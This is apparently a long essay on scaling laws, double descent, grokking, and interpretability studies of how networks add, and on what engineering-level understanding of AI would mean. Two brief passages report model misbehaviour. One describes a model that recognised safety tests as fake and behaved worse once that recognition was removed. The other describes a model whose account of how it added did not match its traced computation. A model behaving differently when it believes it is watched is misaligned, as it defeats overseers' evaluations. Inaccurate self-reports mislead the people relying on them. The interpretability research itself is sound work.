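Twenty tokens per parameter gives the lowest loss for a fixed training budget, but this ratio leaves out the cost of running the model, which also matters to a company with millions of users. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes how developers train small models far beyond this ratio to make them cheap to use. *An Overview of Large Language Models for Statisticians* (2025) reports that models with 8 and 70 billion parameters were still improving at up to 15 trillion tokens, which is almost 1,900 tokens per parameter for the smaller model.

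### Why larger networks did not overfit

Neural networks can do well on new data even when they have far more weights than training examples, enough to memorise randomly assigned labels. Classical statistics gave good reason to expect such large networks to fail. A model with too few adjustable numbers misses real patterns, and one with too many overfits, meaning that it fits the accidents of its training examples. On this reasoning, error on new examples should fall and then rise as the model grows.

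A small calculation shows how this can happen. The task is to predict a hidden number z from p noisy measurements of it. Each measurement is z plus an independent error, and both z and the errors follow a bell curve with mean 0 and variance 1. The learner has 20 examples and fits one weight per measurement by least squares. Up to p = 18, the average squared error on new examples is

1/(p + 1) × 19/(19 − p)

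The first factor is the error that would remain with the best possible weights, and it falls as p grows. The second is the penalty for estimating p weights from only 20 examples, and it rises with p. With 9 measurements the error reaches a minimum of 0.19, so a classical statistician would stop there. With 18 it is 1.0, no better than always guessing zero, and with 19 or 20 the average error is infinite.

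Beyond 20 measurements, many sets of weights fit all the examples perfectly. Gradient descent starting from zero finds the set with the smallest sum of squares. This set spreads the weight over many measurements, so their errors largely cancel. With 200 measurements the error is just under 0.01, and as p grows further it approaches 0.003. The error falls, rises and falls again, a pattern known as double descent.

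Adding measurements works so well here because each one contains information about z. If they were pure noise, the second descent would not bring the error nearly as low. Adding training examples can also increase the error for a while. A learner with 200 measurements does well with 20 examples, but with 200 examples its error is back at the peak.

Double descent also occurs in neural networks, where it is harder to explain. *The scaling hypothesis* (Branwen, 2020) lists it among the heavily debated questions about them. It matters less for large language models, which usually have plenty of data. Chinchilla was trained on 20 tokens per parameter, less than one full pass through its text collection, so it had little opportunity to memorise. Kaplan and colleagues observed overfitting when there was too little data for the model's size, and found that a model eight times larger needed about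 five times as much data to avoid a loss of performance.

### Two arguments for scale

The best-known argument for relying on computation comes from Rich Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward). Sutton (2019), in *The Bitter Lesson*, makes four observations about the history of AI:

1. Researchers have often tried to build their own knowledge into their systems.
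2. This always helps in the short term, and they find it satisfying.
3. In the long run it stops helping, and can even hold back progress.
4. Breakthroughs eventually come from the opposite approach, which scales up computation through search and learning.

Sutton reasons that computation keeps getting exponentially cheaper, so a method that can use more of it will eventually overtake one that cannot. His examples are chess, Go, speech recognition and computer vision. In chess, a program using massive search beat the world champion in 1997, to the dismay of researchers who had tried to capture human understanding of the game. He concludes that people should build in only general methods for discovering things, and leave out what they have already discovered.

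This is a generalisation from four cases that Sutton chose. They are still impressive, because in each one many capable people had committed to the opposite approach. But his account of vision includes an exception, since he says modern networks use the notion of convolution and "certain kinds of invariances". Convolution applies the same small filter everywhere in an image, which builds in the human knowledge that a cat looks much the same on the left as on the right.

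Sutton also writes that people should stop looking for simple ways to think about the contents of minds. That comes close to the dispensability claim, but his history does not support it. The chess and speech researchers lost because they built their ideas into the system beforehand, not because they examined a trained system to find out what it had learned.

Branwen, who writes as Gwern, made a bolder argument in *The Scaling Hypothesis* after OpenAI released GPT-3 in 2020. GPT-3 was 117 times larger than its predecessor and had much the same simple design. Its loss fell as the scaling laws had predicted, and it could pick up new tasks from a few examples in a prompt, which nobody had designed it to do. *The Scaling Hypothesis* gathers similar cases from other areas. For example, game-playing networks trained on hundreds of levels did worse on new levels, while those trained on thousands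 began to generalise.

Branwen suggests an explanation for these cases: a large network contains many smaller models, and training finds the superficial ones first. For example, a table of memorised sums is easier to learn than arithmetic. But no table could hold all the sums in a large and varied enough collection of text, so eventually the simplest model that predicts the text well does arithmetic. If the same is true of other abilities, then intelligence is simple units and learning rules applied to enough varied experience, and more computation will produce more of it.

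The evidence about GPT-3's loss is strong, but the explanation is a guess, and Branwen presents it as one. The last step is the weakest because it extends a trend in the loss to a claim about intelligence in general, and Branwen asks in the same essay how anyone could predict which abilities will emerge when. The essay's details are also dated. Branwen looked ahead to models with trillions of parameters, but two years later Chinchilla beat GPT-3 with fewer than half as many parameters and more data. That result supports the importance of scale, but it took over 400 training runs to learn how to divide computing power between parameters and data.

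### What else the record depended on

Kaplan and colleagues produced the first smooth curves by training on selected text. They used web pages that Reddit users had linked to, and kept only those whose links had earned at least three "karma", or approval points, as a rough sign that people had found the page interesting or useful. The choice of data can also change how much training is best. Besiroglu and colleagues mention a study by Bi and others, which found that better data lowers the optimal number of tokens per parameter.

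Architecture mattered much less, within limits. Kaplan and colleagues changed the ratio of a Transformer's width to its depth by a factor of 40 with only a slight effect on the loss. But these models were all Transformers trained to predict the next token, and people had spent years arriving at that architecture and objective.

The smooth curves also depend on careful tuning. Lourie, Cho and colleagues (2026) looked for a scaling law in models of 4 to 34 million parameters in *Small-Scale Experiments*. When they tried 4 combinations of hyperparameters at each scale, no law was visible. With 64 combinations it appeared but was imprecise, and it was accurate only with 256. Tuning became easier as the models grew. The share of combinations that came close to the best loss rose from 7.9% at 4 million parameters to 28.1% at 134 million. But people often learn how to build large models from small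 ones, which are harder to tune.

Credit for recent progress is hard to divide between scale and new methods. One approach is to measure a new method by how much computation it saves. Kimi K2's sparser use of experts, for example, reduced the computation needed by an estimated factor of 1.69. If loss falls with computation according to a power law with an exponent of 0.05, that saving is equivalent to reducing loss by only about 2.6%, so a method of this kind has to be combined with many others, or with a lot more hardware, to make a visible difference. Chinchilla's advantage over Gopher, by contrast, came entirely from using the same amount of computation better.

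Lourie and colleagues cite estimates that experiments, rather than final training runs, account for most of the computing cost of developing a model. If they are right, part of the money companies spend on scale goes toward finding better methods. The estimates do not show how much progress scale or methods would have produced alone, and that question may have no exact answer, because some methods help only at large scale.

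### What more training cannot fix

Training lowers the loss, so if the loss measures the wrong thing, more training will make the network better at the wrong thing. Suppose a question appears many times in the training text, and 30% of the answers repeat a popular mistake. A language model reaches its lowest loss on this question by giving the mistake a probability of 0.3. Training on more text of the same kind will bring the probability closer to 0.3, not to zero. People can change the objective or the data, but that is a change to the setup rather than more training.

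A shortage of training data also limits how low the loss can go. In the Hoffmann formula, an infinitely large model still has a loss of E + B/D^β. With Gopher's 300 billion tokens that is 1.949, so making the model larger could not have brought the loss below this figure. The formula also covers only the average loss on text similar to the training text. Kaplan and colleagues found that as this loss fell, the loss on other kinds of writing, such as books and Wikipedia, fell with it and stayed higher by a roughly constant amount. Improvements should therefore carry over to slightly different text, but they do not supply facts that the training text lacks.

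The loss can also fall without the model gaining the ability people want. In *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025) re-examined 46 tasks from an earlier study to see how performance changed as the loss fell. Only 18, or 39%, improved smoothly and predictably. On the others, performance got worse, went up and down, showed no trend, was too noisy to read or jumped suddenly.

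Some of this irregularity comes from how people measure it. Scores on BoolQ, a reading task, showed no trend in one set of models because the models' losses were too close together, but a trend appeared in another set with a wider range of losses. Scores on a test of common sense went up and down in one study and followed a smooth curve in another. Measuring the loss on code instead of web text could reverse which of two training datasets seemed better for a task.

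On the other side, *Capability Salience Vector* (2025) describes a study by Owen in which performance on two large collections of tasks followed an S-shaped curve that could be used for prediction. The 2026 paper by Lourie and colleagues also relies on a finding by Mayilvahanan and others that models trained on the same data to the same loss have the same abilities, even if their sizes and architectures differ. That finding is compatible with the 39%. Two models with a loss of 2.0 may be equally good at arithmetic, but nobody may know how good a model with a loss of 1.9 will be until someone trains one.

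### How far ahead people can tell

A fair test of the sufficiency claim requires saying in advance how much training is enough. Scaling laws let people do this for the loss. Videau and colleagues' predictions for a known recipe at a moderately larger scale were typically within a percent or two. But a small error in the predicted loss can mean a large error in the training budget. The corrected Hoffmann formula implies that lowering Chinchilla's loss by 1% would take about twice the computation.

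Predictions further beyond the data are much less certain. In *Ambiguous Fits*, Mlodozeniec and Frei (2026) fitted the Hoffmann formula to four published sets of training runs in the standard way. They then searched for other constants that fitted the same runs at least as well, and compared the predictions at up to 300 times the largest amount of computation in the data. Predictions of how much computation a given loss would require differed by a factor of 14 to 146, depending on the dataset. Part of the difference arose because the standard method had not found the best constants. But on artificial data, predictions from two fits within 1% of the best possible still differed by a factor of about 75.

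Theory cannot yet narrow down how much training is enough. Simon and colleagues write that nobody knows why the loss follows a power law or what determines the exponent, and that no existing theory can reliably predict the exponent from the data and the architecture. People have to measure it for each new recipe, and *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) accordingly treats a scaling law as a local empirical model. According to Nguyen, the prediction that more computation helps also usually holds only in closely related settings.

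The better forecasts of particular abilities start from the models' performance so far. *Neural Neural Scaling Laws* (2026) trains a neural network to continue a model's accuracy curve from its earlier results. On 66 tasks, its average error was 1.99 percentage points, compared with 3.56 for a standard S-shaped formula. This approach fits the folk view, since it uses one network that nobody understands to predict another. Because it needs data from early in training, the forecast is available only after training has started. In some small experiments, performance on new examples suddenly improves long after the training loss has flattened (an effect called grokking), so a levelled-off curve is not a safe sign that training is finished.

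GPT-3 is hard to fit to a single threshold. Its makers trained it on fewer than two tokens per parameter, which was far too little text for its size by the later formula. That was still enough for it to learn tasks from a few examples, but they could only find that out by trying it.

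## What training leaves inside a network

Grokking, the late jump in performance on new examples, occurs in networks small enough for researchers to analyze in detail. They have worked out most of the learned configuration of one such network, which gives a concrete example of how a network configures itself.

### Late success on arithmetic tables

In *Grokking* (2022), Power, Burda and colleagues trained small Transformers to fill in missing entries in tables of modular arithmetic, which keeps only the remainder after dividing by a fixed number, the modulus. For example, 5 + 4 is 2 modulo 7, because dividing 9 by 7 leaves 2. The input represented each number as an arbitrary symbol, so nothing in it indicated that 5 comes after 4, or even that the symbols stood for numbers.

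In one run, a network with about 400,000 weights trained on half of the table for division modulo 97. Within 1,000 steps it got nearly all of that half right. It showed almost no sign of learning on the other half until about 100,000 steps, and it took close to a million to get nearly all of it right. Anyone who stopped training at 10,000 steps would reasonably have concluded that the network had only memorised its examples.

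More training did not always help. On the formula x³ + xy² + y modulo 97, networks memorised their examples but did not generalise within 100,000 steps, even when trained on 95% of the table. It is unknown whether they would have generalised with longer training.

The learning rate also had to fall within a range spanning about a factor of ten. On one task where examples were already scarce, removing another 1% of the table increased the typical time to generalise by 40% to 50%. The most useful addition was weight decay, which shrinks every weight slightly at each step, so that a weight stays large only if the gradient keeps pushing it up. Weight decay more than halved the number of examples needed, compared with most other changes tested.

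Grokking also occurs outside arithmetic. Liu, Michaud and Tegmark (2022), in *Omnigrok*, induced it in networks trained on images, language and molecules, and eliminated it on arithmetic. Miller, O'Neill and Bui (2023), in *Grokking Beyond Neural Networks*, found it in linear regression and other methods that don't use neural networks.

### A network that adds by rotation

Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, trained a one-layer Transformer to add modulo 113. The network had four attention heads, 512 neurons and roughly 225,000 weights. It trained for 40,000 steps on 30% of the 12,769 (113 × 113) possible sums, using all of them at every step. It quickly got every training sum right, and after about 10,000 steps its accuracy on the other 70% rose to nearly 100%.

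The method they found in its weights uses circles. Suppose the numbers 0 to 112 sit evenly around a circle, like the hours on a clock. Adding b to a then means starting at a and turning through b's angle, and going past the top takes care of the remainder. A network can't turn a dial, but it can approximate the multiplications and additions in two formulas from school trigonometry:

cos(x + y) = cos x cos y − sin x sin y

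sin(x + y) = sin x cos y + cos x sin y

The network uses several circles at once. On the circle with frequency k, the number a sits at the angle 2πka/113, so with k = 2 neighbouring numbers are two places apart and the sequence goes round twice. The network works out a sum in four steps:

1. It looks up the cosine and sine of the angles for a and b on each circle.
2. It combines them, using the formulas above, into the cosine and sine for a + b.
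3. For each possible answer c, it computes cos(2πk(a + b − c)/113), which is 1 if c is right and less than 1 if c is wrong.
4. It adds up these values over the circles and picks the c with the highest total.

A modulus of 7 makes this easier to follow. Let a = 5 and b = 4. With k = 1, one place on the circle is 360°/7, or about 51.4°. The number 5 is at 257.1°, with cosine −0.2225 and sine −0.9749, and 4 is at 205.7°, with cosine −0.9010 and sine −0.4339. The formulas give

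cosine: (−0.2225)(−0.9010) − (−0.9749)(−0.4339) = −0.2225

sine: (−0.9749)(−0.9010) + (−0.2225)(−0.4339) = 0.9749

This is the point at 102.9°, which is the position of 2. The score for each answer c is the sum of cos(2πk(5 + 4 − c)/7) over k = 1, 2 and 3. (Higher frequencies only repeat the same cosines.)

| Answer c | k = 1 | k = 2 | k = 3 | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −0.22 | −0.90 | 0.62 | −0.5 |
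| 1 | 0.62 | −0.22 | −0.90 | −0.5 |
| **2** | **1** | **1** | **1** | **3** |
| 3 | 0.62 | −0.22 | −0.90 | −0.5 |
| 4 | −0.22 | −0.90 | 0.62 | −0.5 |
| 5 | −0.90 | 0.62 | −0.22 | −0.5 |
| 6 | −0.90 | 0.62 | −0.22 | −0.5 |

One circle would have been enough to pick out the 2, but only with a score of 1 against 0.62 for its neighbours. The other circles place those neighbours further from it, which increases the margin to 3.5.

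Real networks use only a few of the available frequencies. With a modulus of 113 there are 56, and this network relies on five of them: 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52. If all five count equally, the right answer scores 5 and the closest wrong answer about 2.6. The network also scales up the scores before turning them into probabilities. On new sums, the wrong answers together have an average probability of about one in four million.

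Nanda and colleagues did not rely on the method merely looking plausible. They changed the network in ways that should do damage only if their account was wrong, and in other ways that should do damage only if it was right:

- Removing any one of the five frequencies from the outputs raised the loss sharply, while removing any other frequency did no harm.
- Removing everything except the five frequencies cut the loss by 70%, apparently because the rest was noise.
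- Replacing 433 of the 512 neurons with simple formulas in sines and cosines raised the loss by only 3% and left the accuracy unchanged.
- The neurons affect the output mainly through ten combinations of their values, a cosine and a sine for each frequency. Keeping only these ten halved the loss. Removing them raised it to 5.27, which is worse than guessing at random (4.73).

They then applied the same tests to copies of the network saved earlier in training. For the first 1,400 steps the network memorised the training sums, and the five frequencies played no part. Over the next 8,000 steps its performance on both training sums and new ones hardly changed, but removing the five frequencies damaged its answers on the training sums more and more, because the rotation method was gradually replacing the memorised answers. Between about 9,400 and 14,000 steps, weight decay removed what remained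 of the memorised answers, and only then did accuracy on new sums jump.

The network eventually replaces its memorised table with rotation because rotation needs smaller weights. *Explaining grokking through circuit efficiency* (2023) also treats grokking as a competition between a memorising and a generalising part of the network. The networks Nanda and colleagues trained did not grok without weight decay or something similar. But the division network that took a million steps to generalise had no weight decay, so how much weight decay matters probably depends on the rest of the setup.

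This is a remarkably full explanation, but they write that they still lack a general way to predict when the jump will come. Others have tried to use the explanation. *The Geometric Inductive Bias of Grokking* (2026) builds the circular structure into the network from the start to try to skip the memorising phase.

### Similar networks, different methods

Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Clock and the Pizza*, found that networks trained on the same task can learn different methods, so a single explanation does not cover them all. They trained Transformers to add modulo 59, some with ordinary attention and some with attention fixed at a constant value. Both kinds of network placed the numbers on circles. The network with ordinary attention then added angles, a method they call the clock, while the network with fixed attention used a different method, which they call the pizza.

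The pizza method takes the point halfway between the two numbers. On a clock face, the pairs that add up to 2 include 1 and 1, 12 and 2, and 11 and 3. Their halfway points all lie on the line through 1 and 7. Each possible answer has its own line through the centre, so a network can find the answer by identifying which line the halfway point is on.

This fails if the two numbers are opposite each other. The halfway point between 1 and 7 is the centre of the clock, and so is the halfway point between 2 and 8, although the answers are 8 and 10. The formula for the pizza score accordingly contains an extra factor:

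clock: cos(2πk(a + b − c)/p)

pizza: |cos(πk(a − b)/p)| × cos(2πk(a + b − c)/p)

Here p is the modulus, and the extra factor shrinks towards zero as a and b approach opposite sides of the circle. In the example with modulus 7, the factor is 0.90, 0.62 and 0.22 for the three frequencies, so the right answer scores 1.75 instead of 3, still well above the best wrong answer at 0.22. Numbers that are opposite on one circle are not opposite on another, so when the factor is small on one circle, the others can compensate. In the network with fixed attention, one circle gave 32.8% accuracy and three gave 91.4%.

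The method a network learns depends on its components. The clock method multiplies the two inputs, which attention can do. The pizza method needs only absolute values, which are easy to make from ReLUs. When Zhong and colleagues gradually increased the strength of attention, networks switched fairly sharply from pizza to clock, and wider networks switched at a higher strength. Some networks may use a mixture of both.

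When Zhong and colleagues kept a single circle of the pizza network, the pizza formula accounted for about 99% of the variation in its outputs, but the clock formula accounted for about 75%. A researcher who had considered only the clock formula might easily have taken 75% for a decent fit with some noise and wrongly concluded that the network used the clock method.

Many networks used neither method. By a strict standard, only 34.31% of the one-layer Transformers arranged the numbers in circles, and the share was between 6% and 12% for those with two to four layers. Others arranged the numbers along a line or a three-dimensional curve, and Zhong and colleagues left most of those networks unexplained. Networks of all these kinds reached 100% accuracy on the sums they had not seen. Because there are only 59 × 59 sums, the networks' internal differences don't lead to different answers in use,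 as they can in cases of underspecification.

McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues (2025), in *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks*, argue that the clock and the pizza are versions of a more general method. They compare it to the Chinese remainder theorem, which shows how to recover a number from its remainders. For example, if a number below 91 leaves 3 when divided by 7 and 10 when divided by 13, it must be 10. In the networks, the neurons of each frequency narrow the answer down to a group of candidates, and only the right answer is in every group. Their theory predicts that the number of frequencies needed grows only with the logarithm of the modulus, and their experimental results for clocks, pizzas and simpler networks matched this prediction.

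Whether two networks "do the same thing" depends on how much detail the description includes. According to McCracken and colleagues, researchers had earlier proposed a general account in which networks learn a generalised form of rotation for other operations too, including shuffling lists. But a later team analysed networks trained on shuffling under identical conditions and found a different mechanism.

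### How language models add

Nobody programs a language model to add, and most of its training text is not about arithmetic. In the thought experiment "Artificial Addition", people try to build a calculator without understanding arithmetic. The builders of language models are in a similar position, except that they understand arithmetic but not how their models do it.

In *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025) studied three models with 6 to 8 billion parameters on all 10,000 sums of two whole numbers from 0 to 99. The best, Llama 3.1 8B, got 98.0% right, and GPT-J, which they examined most closely, got 80.5%. They found that the models represent a number by its position on a line and on four circles with periods 2, 5, 10 and 100, which together form a helix. For example, the number 17 is at 1 on the circle of period 2, at 2 on the circle of period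 5 and at 7 on the circle of period 10.

To test whether GPT-J uses the helix, researchers ran it on a sum with the wrong first number. They overwrote the internal values for that number with those the helix formula gives for the right one, and measured how much the right answer's score rose. The score rose by 7.21 with the helix values, compared with 8.34 with the model's actual values for the right number and 6.13 with a standard statistical summary that had the same number of components. The helix therefore seems to capture most of what matters for addition. On three of five other tasks, including multiplying by 1.5, it did worse than the statistical summary, so the models probably represent numbers in other ways as well.

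Kantamneni and Tegmark also traced which of GPT-J's 28 layers carry out each step of addition. Attention heads, mostly in layers 9 to 14, bring the two numbers together. Layers 14 to 18 build the helix for the sum, and layers 19 to 27 turn it into an answer. When the researchers left 1% of the neurons unchanged and fixed the rest at their average values, the model still got 80% of the test sums right.

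The researchers suspect that the model uses the trigonometric formulas to get from the two helices to the third, but they could not isolate this crucial step. They point out that Nanda and colleagues had not isolated it in the small network either. Their tests also used only sums the model gets right. They cite Nikankin and others, who argue that language models add using a collection of rules of thumb rather than a definite algorithm.

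A year later, Feucht, Haklay and colleagues (2026), in *Arithmetic in the Wild*, found that Llama 3.1 8B uses the same machinery to add months. Asked what month is six months after August, it first computes 6 + 8 = 14, then converts 14 into February. The model also represents the months in a circle, but it doesn't do the sum there, although that would be more direct. Feucht and colleagues found 28 neurons, about 0.2% of one layer, that take part in all the tasks of this kind they tested. The neurons divide into separate groups, each handling one period.

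To confirm that the model uses these circles, the researchers changed the positions on them, and the month in the answer changed. But Goodfire's *A Geometric Calculator Inside a Neural Network*, a plainer account of the same work, says they had to strengthen the signal to many times its natural size, and calls the story "compelling, but incomplete". *A Mechanistic Study of Algorithmic Generalization in Diffusion Models on Modular Arithmetic* (2026) found the same trigonometric method in an image-generating network trained to do modular addition with pictures.

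### Reading a model through its features

In these studies of addition, researchers looked for structure that mathematicians already knew how to describe. For most of what a language model does, nobody knows what to look for. Looking at single neurons rarely helps, because one neuron typically responds to many unrelated things. This is probably because the model represents more concepts than it has neurons, so it has to spread each concept over several.

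A sparse autoencoder is a second network that researchers train to undo this mixing. It rewrites the model's internal values h at some layer as a sum of a few items from a very long list:

h ≈ f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + … + f_m d_m

Each d is a fixed pattern of values called a feature, and f is how strongly that feature is active. A common training objective is the squared error of the reconstruction plus a penalty on the sizes of the f's. The penalty makes nearly all the f's zero for any one input. People then read the texts on which a feature is active and give the feature a label, such as "Texas".

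In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) used a related tool with 30 million features on Claude 3.5 Haiku, one of Anthropic's commercial models. The tool imitates what the model's neurons compute, so researchers can trace how features in one layer affect features in later ones. Given the words "the capital of the state containing Dallas is", the model activated features for Texas before answering Austin. When Lindsey and colleagues suppressed the Texas features and activated those for California, the model answered Sacramento. This is good evidence that the model used Texas as an intermediate step, though they also found a more direct path from Dallas to Austin.

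They traced addition in the same way. For 36 + 59, one path through the model produced a rough estimate of the total, and another worked out that numbers ending in 6 and 9 add up to a number ending in 5. Together the two paths gave 95. The last-digit path may be much the same as the circle of period 10 in other models.

When someone asked Claude how it had got the answer, it described the school method of adding the 6 and the 9, carrying the 1, and then adding the tens. That method is correct, but it did not match the computation Lindsey and colleagues had traced. The model most likely learned to explain sums from texts in which people explain them, and learned to do sums separately because predicting the next token required it. So people cannot find out what is in a learned configuration just by asking the model.

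### How much of a large model this explains

Nobody has a meaningful percentage for how much of a large model is understood. Lindsey and colleagues estimate that their method gave them satisfying insight on about a quarter of the prompts they tried. Even on those prompts, they say, they captured only a small fraction of the model's mechanisms, and the published cases are the ones that worked.

The method leaves some of the model's computation unexplained. The features never reproduce the model's internal values exactly, so for each prompt the researchers add correction terms, called error nodes, which they cannot interpret. They also take the attention patterns from the original model without explaining why one token draws on another. Because they study an imitation of the model, each finding is a hypothesis until they intervene in the original and see the effect they expected.

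In March 2025, Google DeepMind's interpretability team reported negative results from using sparse autoencoders on a practical task, detecting harmful intent in what users write. A linear probe, a simple weighted sum of the model's internal values, did better than detectors built from the autoencoders' features, especially on kinds of prompts that were not in its training data. The team then gave sparse autoencoder research lower priority. The result supports the dispensability claim on one task, because the better detector required no understanding of what the model had learned, but it doesn't show that the features are meaningless.

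More recent work goes further in some directions. Gurnee and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, introduced a tool called the Jacobian lens, which translates a model's internal values at any layer into a list of words they make it more likely to produce. For each layer ℓ, it uses one table of numbers:

J_ℓ = average of ∂h_final/∂h_ℓ

The derivative measures how a small change in the values at layer ℓ changes the values at the last layer, for the same token and later ones. The researchers average it over a thousand prompts so that it reflects the model's general tendencies rather than its behavior on one text. Multiplying the values at layer ℓ by this average, J_ℓ, and applying the model's usual output step gives a ranking of words.

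When the experimenters asked Claude Sonnet 4.5, a later Anthropic model, to count to five, the lens showed words like "halfway" and "done" that were in neither the prompt nor the answer. When they suppressed the representations that the lens picks out, the model still wrote fluently but struggled with the more complex reasoning it does without writing out the steps.

In some safety tests, the lens showed words such as "fake" and "fictional", which suggests that the model represented the situation as a test. When the researchers removed these representations, the model sometimes behaved badly in ways it had not before. The original test results alone would therefore have made the model look safer than it was.

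They also used their findings to design a new kind of training, in which a model learned to state ethical principles when interrupted and asked to reflect. The model's behaviour improved even when nobody interrupted it, and removing the representations this training had created largely undid the improvement. This result counts against the dispensability claim, though how strongly depends on what ordinary training could have achieved with similar resources.

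Gurnee and colleagues call the lens an imperfect tool. It finds only concepts that correspond to a single token, unless researchers extend it. Its output is noisy and largely uninterpretable in roughly the first third of the layers, and most of the model's features lie outside the set it picks out. The main results come from a company studying its own models, but outsiders can examine readouts for openly available models online.

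### What an explanation costs

Training the network that adds modulo 113 took about 6 × 10¹⁴ arithmetic operations, by the usual estimate of six per weight per token. This is about a billionth of what Chinchilla took, and one graphics card is enough for it. The training ran unattended, but Nanda and colleagues write that explaining the network took "significant amounts of manual effort" and that larger models would need automated methods. The network could already add correctly before anyone knew how it did so.

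An explanation takes less work to reuse than to find. Once Zhong and colleagues knew about both the clock and pizza methods, they could sort trained networks automatically with two measurements, one of which checks whether the outputs depend on the distance between the two inputs. This works for networks that use a known method, but it cannot explain those that arrange their numbers along a line or a curve.

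For language models, the human effort is much greater. Anthropic estimated in 2025 that understanding what its tools showed took a few hours per prompt, even for prompts of tens of words. At three hours each, a thousand prompts would take one person about a year and a half of full-time work, and would yield 250 partial explanations if the method succeeded on a quarter of them. The Jacobian lens takes much less work, since researchers can compute its tables once and then apply them to any text, but it produces only a list of words and does not explain how the model arrived at them.

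## What engineering-level understanding means

The Jacobian lens gives researchers a list of words, while the analysis of the modular-addition network accounts for nearly everything that network does. Both provide some understanding, but an engineer would probably accept only the analysis. The folk view is that nobody needs to understand a network "at an engineering level", and whether that is true depends partly on how much understanding that level requires.

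Engineers who understand a system can do four things:

1. They can predict how it will behave in conditions nobody has tried.
2. They can start from a specification and design a system that meets it.
3. They can find the cause when it goes wrong.
4. They can repair it and know in advance what else the repair will change.

These abilities come in degrees, and engineers rarely have all of them completely. They are also spread across a profession. For example, every part of a power station has some engineer who understands it, even though no single engineer understands them all.

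Walter Vincenti, an aeronautical engineer who became a historian, described this sort of knowledge in *What Engineers Know and How They Know It* (1990). He put the "operational principle" at its centre, meaning how the parts of a device do their separate jobs and together achieve its purpose. Someone who knows it can say what each part is for, which helps with faults as much as with design. Vincenti also counted tables of measurements, rules of thumb and the specification itself as knowledge. American engineers took about 25 years to turn pilots' opinions of how an aeroplane should handle into numbers a designer could aim for. The makers of a chatbot face a similar job in turning a word like "helpful" into measurable targets.

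The philosopher James Woodward argues in *Making Things Happen* (2003) that an explanation lets people answer what-if questions about how a result would have differed if something had been changed. A falling barometer predicts a storm, but pushing the needle down does not cause one. A person who knows only that the two go together can forecast storms but cannot explain them. All four of the engineer's abilities depend on answering what-if questions, because a design or a repair is a change that the engineer has not yet made.

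### Knowledge that falls short

Knowing the equations is not enough. Take three neurons that each add up their weighted inputs and output 1 if the total reaches a threshold, and 0 otherwise. The inputs a and b are each 0 or 1:

h₁ = 1 if a + b ≥ 1

h₂ = 1 if a + b ≥ 2

output = 1 if h₁ − h₂ ≥ 1

This network outputs 1 when exactly one of its inputs is 1. Changing the weight on h₂ in the last line from −1 to 0 makes it output 1 when at least one input is 1. Both versions have the same neurons and connections, so a person who knew only those could not tell which function the network computes.

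That person is missing part of the mechanism. *Unboxing the Black Box* (2025) cites a definition by the philosophers Bechtel and Abrahamsen, in which a mechanism is a structure that performs a function because of its parts, their operations and their organisation. People choose a network's parts and operations, but training settles much of the organisation. In *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (2024), Millière and Buckner call this oversight the "Re-description Fallacy", the mistake of treating phrases like "next-token prediction" or "matrix multiplication" as if they settled questions about causal mechanisms. Gyges makes the same point with rivers. They are just water, but knowing that tells you almost nothing about any particular river.

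Being able to inspect every weight is useful because a researcher can change any of them and see what happens, which no neuroscientist can do with a brain. But a person can read the weights without understanding how the network works. GPT-3 needs about 350 billion multiplications and additions to produce one token, roughly two for each weight, and a person doing one per second would take about 11,000 years.

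The philosopher of science Paul Humphreys introduced the term "epistemic opacity" for situations like this. A process is epistemically opaque to a person at a given time if the person does not know all of its epistemically relevant elements. It is essentially opaque if the person's nature makes it impossible for them ever to know them all. Humphreys was writing about computer simulations, but the term now also appears in discussions of neural networks. Particle physicists use both simulations and neural networks, and *Computer simulations, Machine Learning and the Laplacean Demon* notes that they have begun to acknowledge openly that machine learning is a black box.

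Whether a system is essentially opaque depends on which of its steps count as relevant. If every arithmetic step does, GPT-3 is essentially opaque to everyone, but so is Deep Blue, the IBM program that beat the world chess champion in 1997. Deep Blue examined around 200 million positions a second, yet its engineers understood it because they knew what each kind of step was for and didn't need to follow every one. A trained network is harder to understand because nobody knows in advance which facts about its weights are relevant.

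Engineers with a working training recipe can predict what would happen if they changed the training, but they can predict little about how the trained network will behave. For example, an engineer using μP can work out what learning rate a wide network needs before building it, and still be unable to predict how the finished network will answer a question about a loan.

Fitted regularities are harder to classify, since Vincenti's engineers relied on them all the time. A scaling law does better than a barometer on Woodward's test, because people can change the model's size or the amount of data and the loss changes roughly as the formula predicts. So the law explains something, but only a single average. It also has a shorter reach than the theories of physics. Nguyen gives the example of gravity, since the same gravity that acts on the ground also keeps the Moon in orbit.

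### Five test cases

The definition should give sensible answers about familiar things before anyone applies it to a language model.

| System | Predict | Design | Find faults | Repair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bridge | Yes, for known kinds of load | Yes | Yes | Yes, with few surprises |
| Selectively bred maize | On average, for the selected trait | A few traits at a time | Slowly | Often with surprises |
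| Compiled machine code | As well as the source code | Yes | Yes | Yes, by changing the source |
| Modular-addition network | Yes, for every possible input | Mostly | Mostly | Yes, for simple changes |
| Current language model | The loss and some test scores | Loosely | Occasionally | Unreliably |

For a bridge, one formula can serve for both prediction and design. A beam resting on two supports under an even load sags in the middle by

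δ = 5wL⁴/(384EI)

where w is the load per metre, L is the span, E is the stiffness of the material and I depends on the shape of the cross-section. Suppose a 10-metre beam sags by 10 millimetres. A 12-metre beam under the same load per metre will sag by 10 × 1.2⁴, or about 20.7 millimetres. For a rectangular beam, I grows with the cube of the depth, so making the longer beam 27.5% deeper brings the sag back to 10 millimetres (ignoring its extra weight). Nobody needs to build the beam to find this out.

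Engineers can still fail to predict how a bridge will behave, but they can find the fault and repair it. London's Millennium Bridge opened in June 2000, swayed from side to side under the crowds and closed two days later. Its engineers found that people who feel a bridge sway adjust their steps in a way that pushes it further. They worked out how much damping would cancel the effect, fitted about 90 dampers and reopened the bridge in 2002. Because of their work, later designers check for this kind of load.

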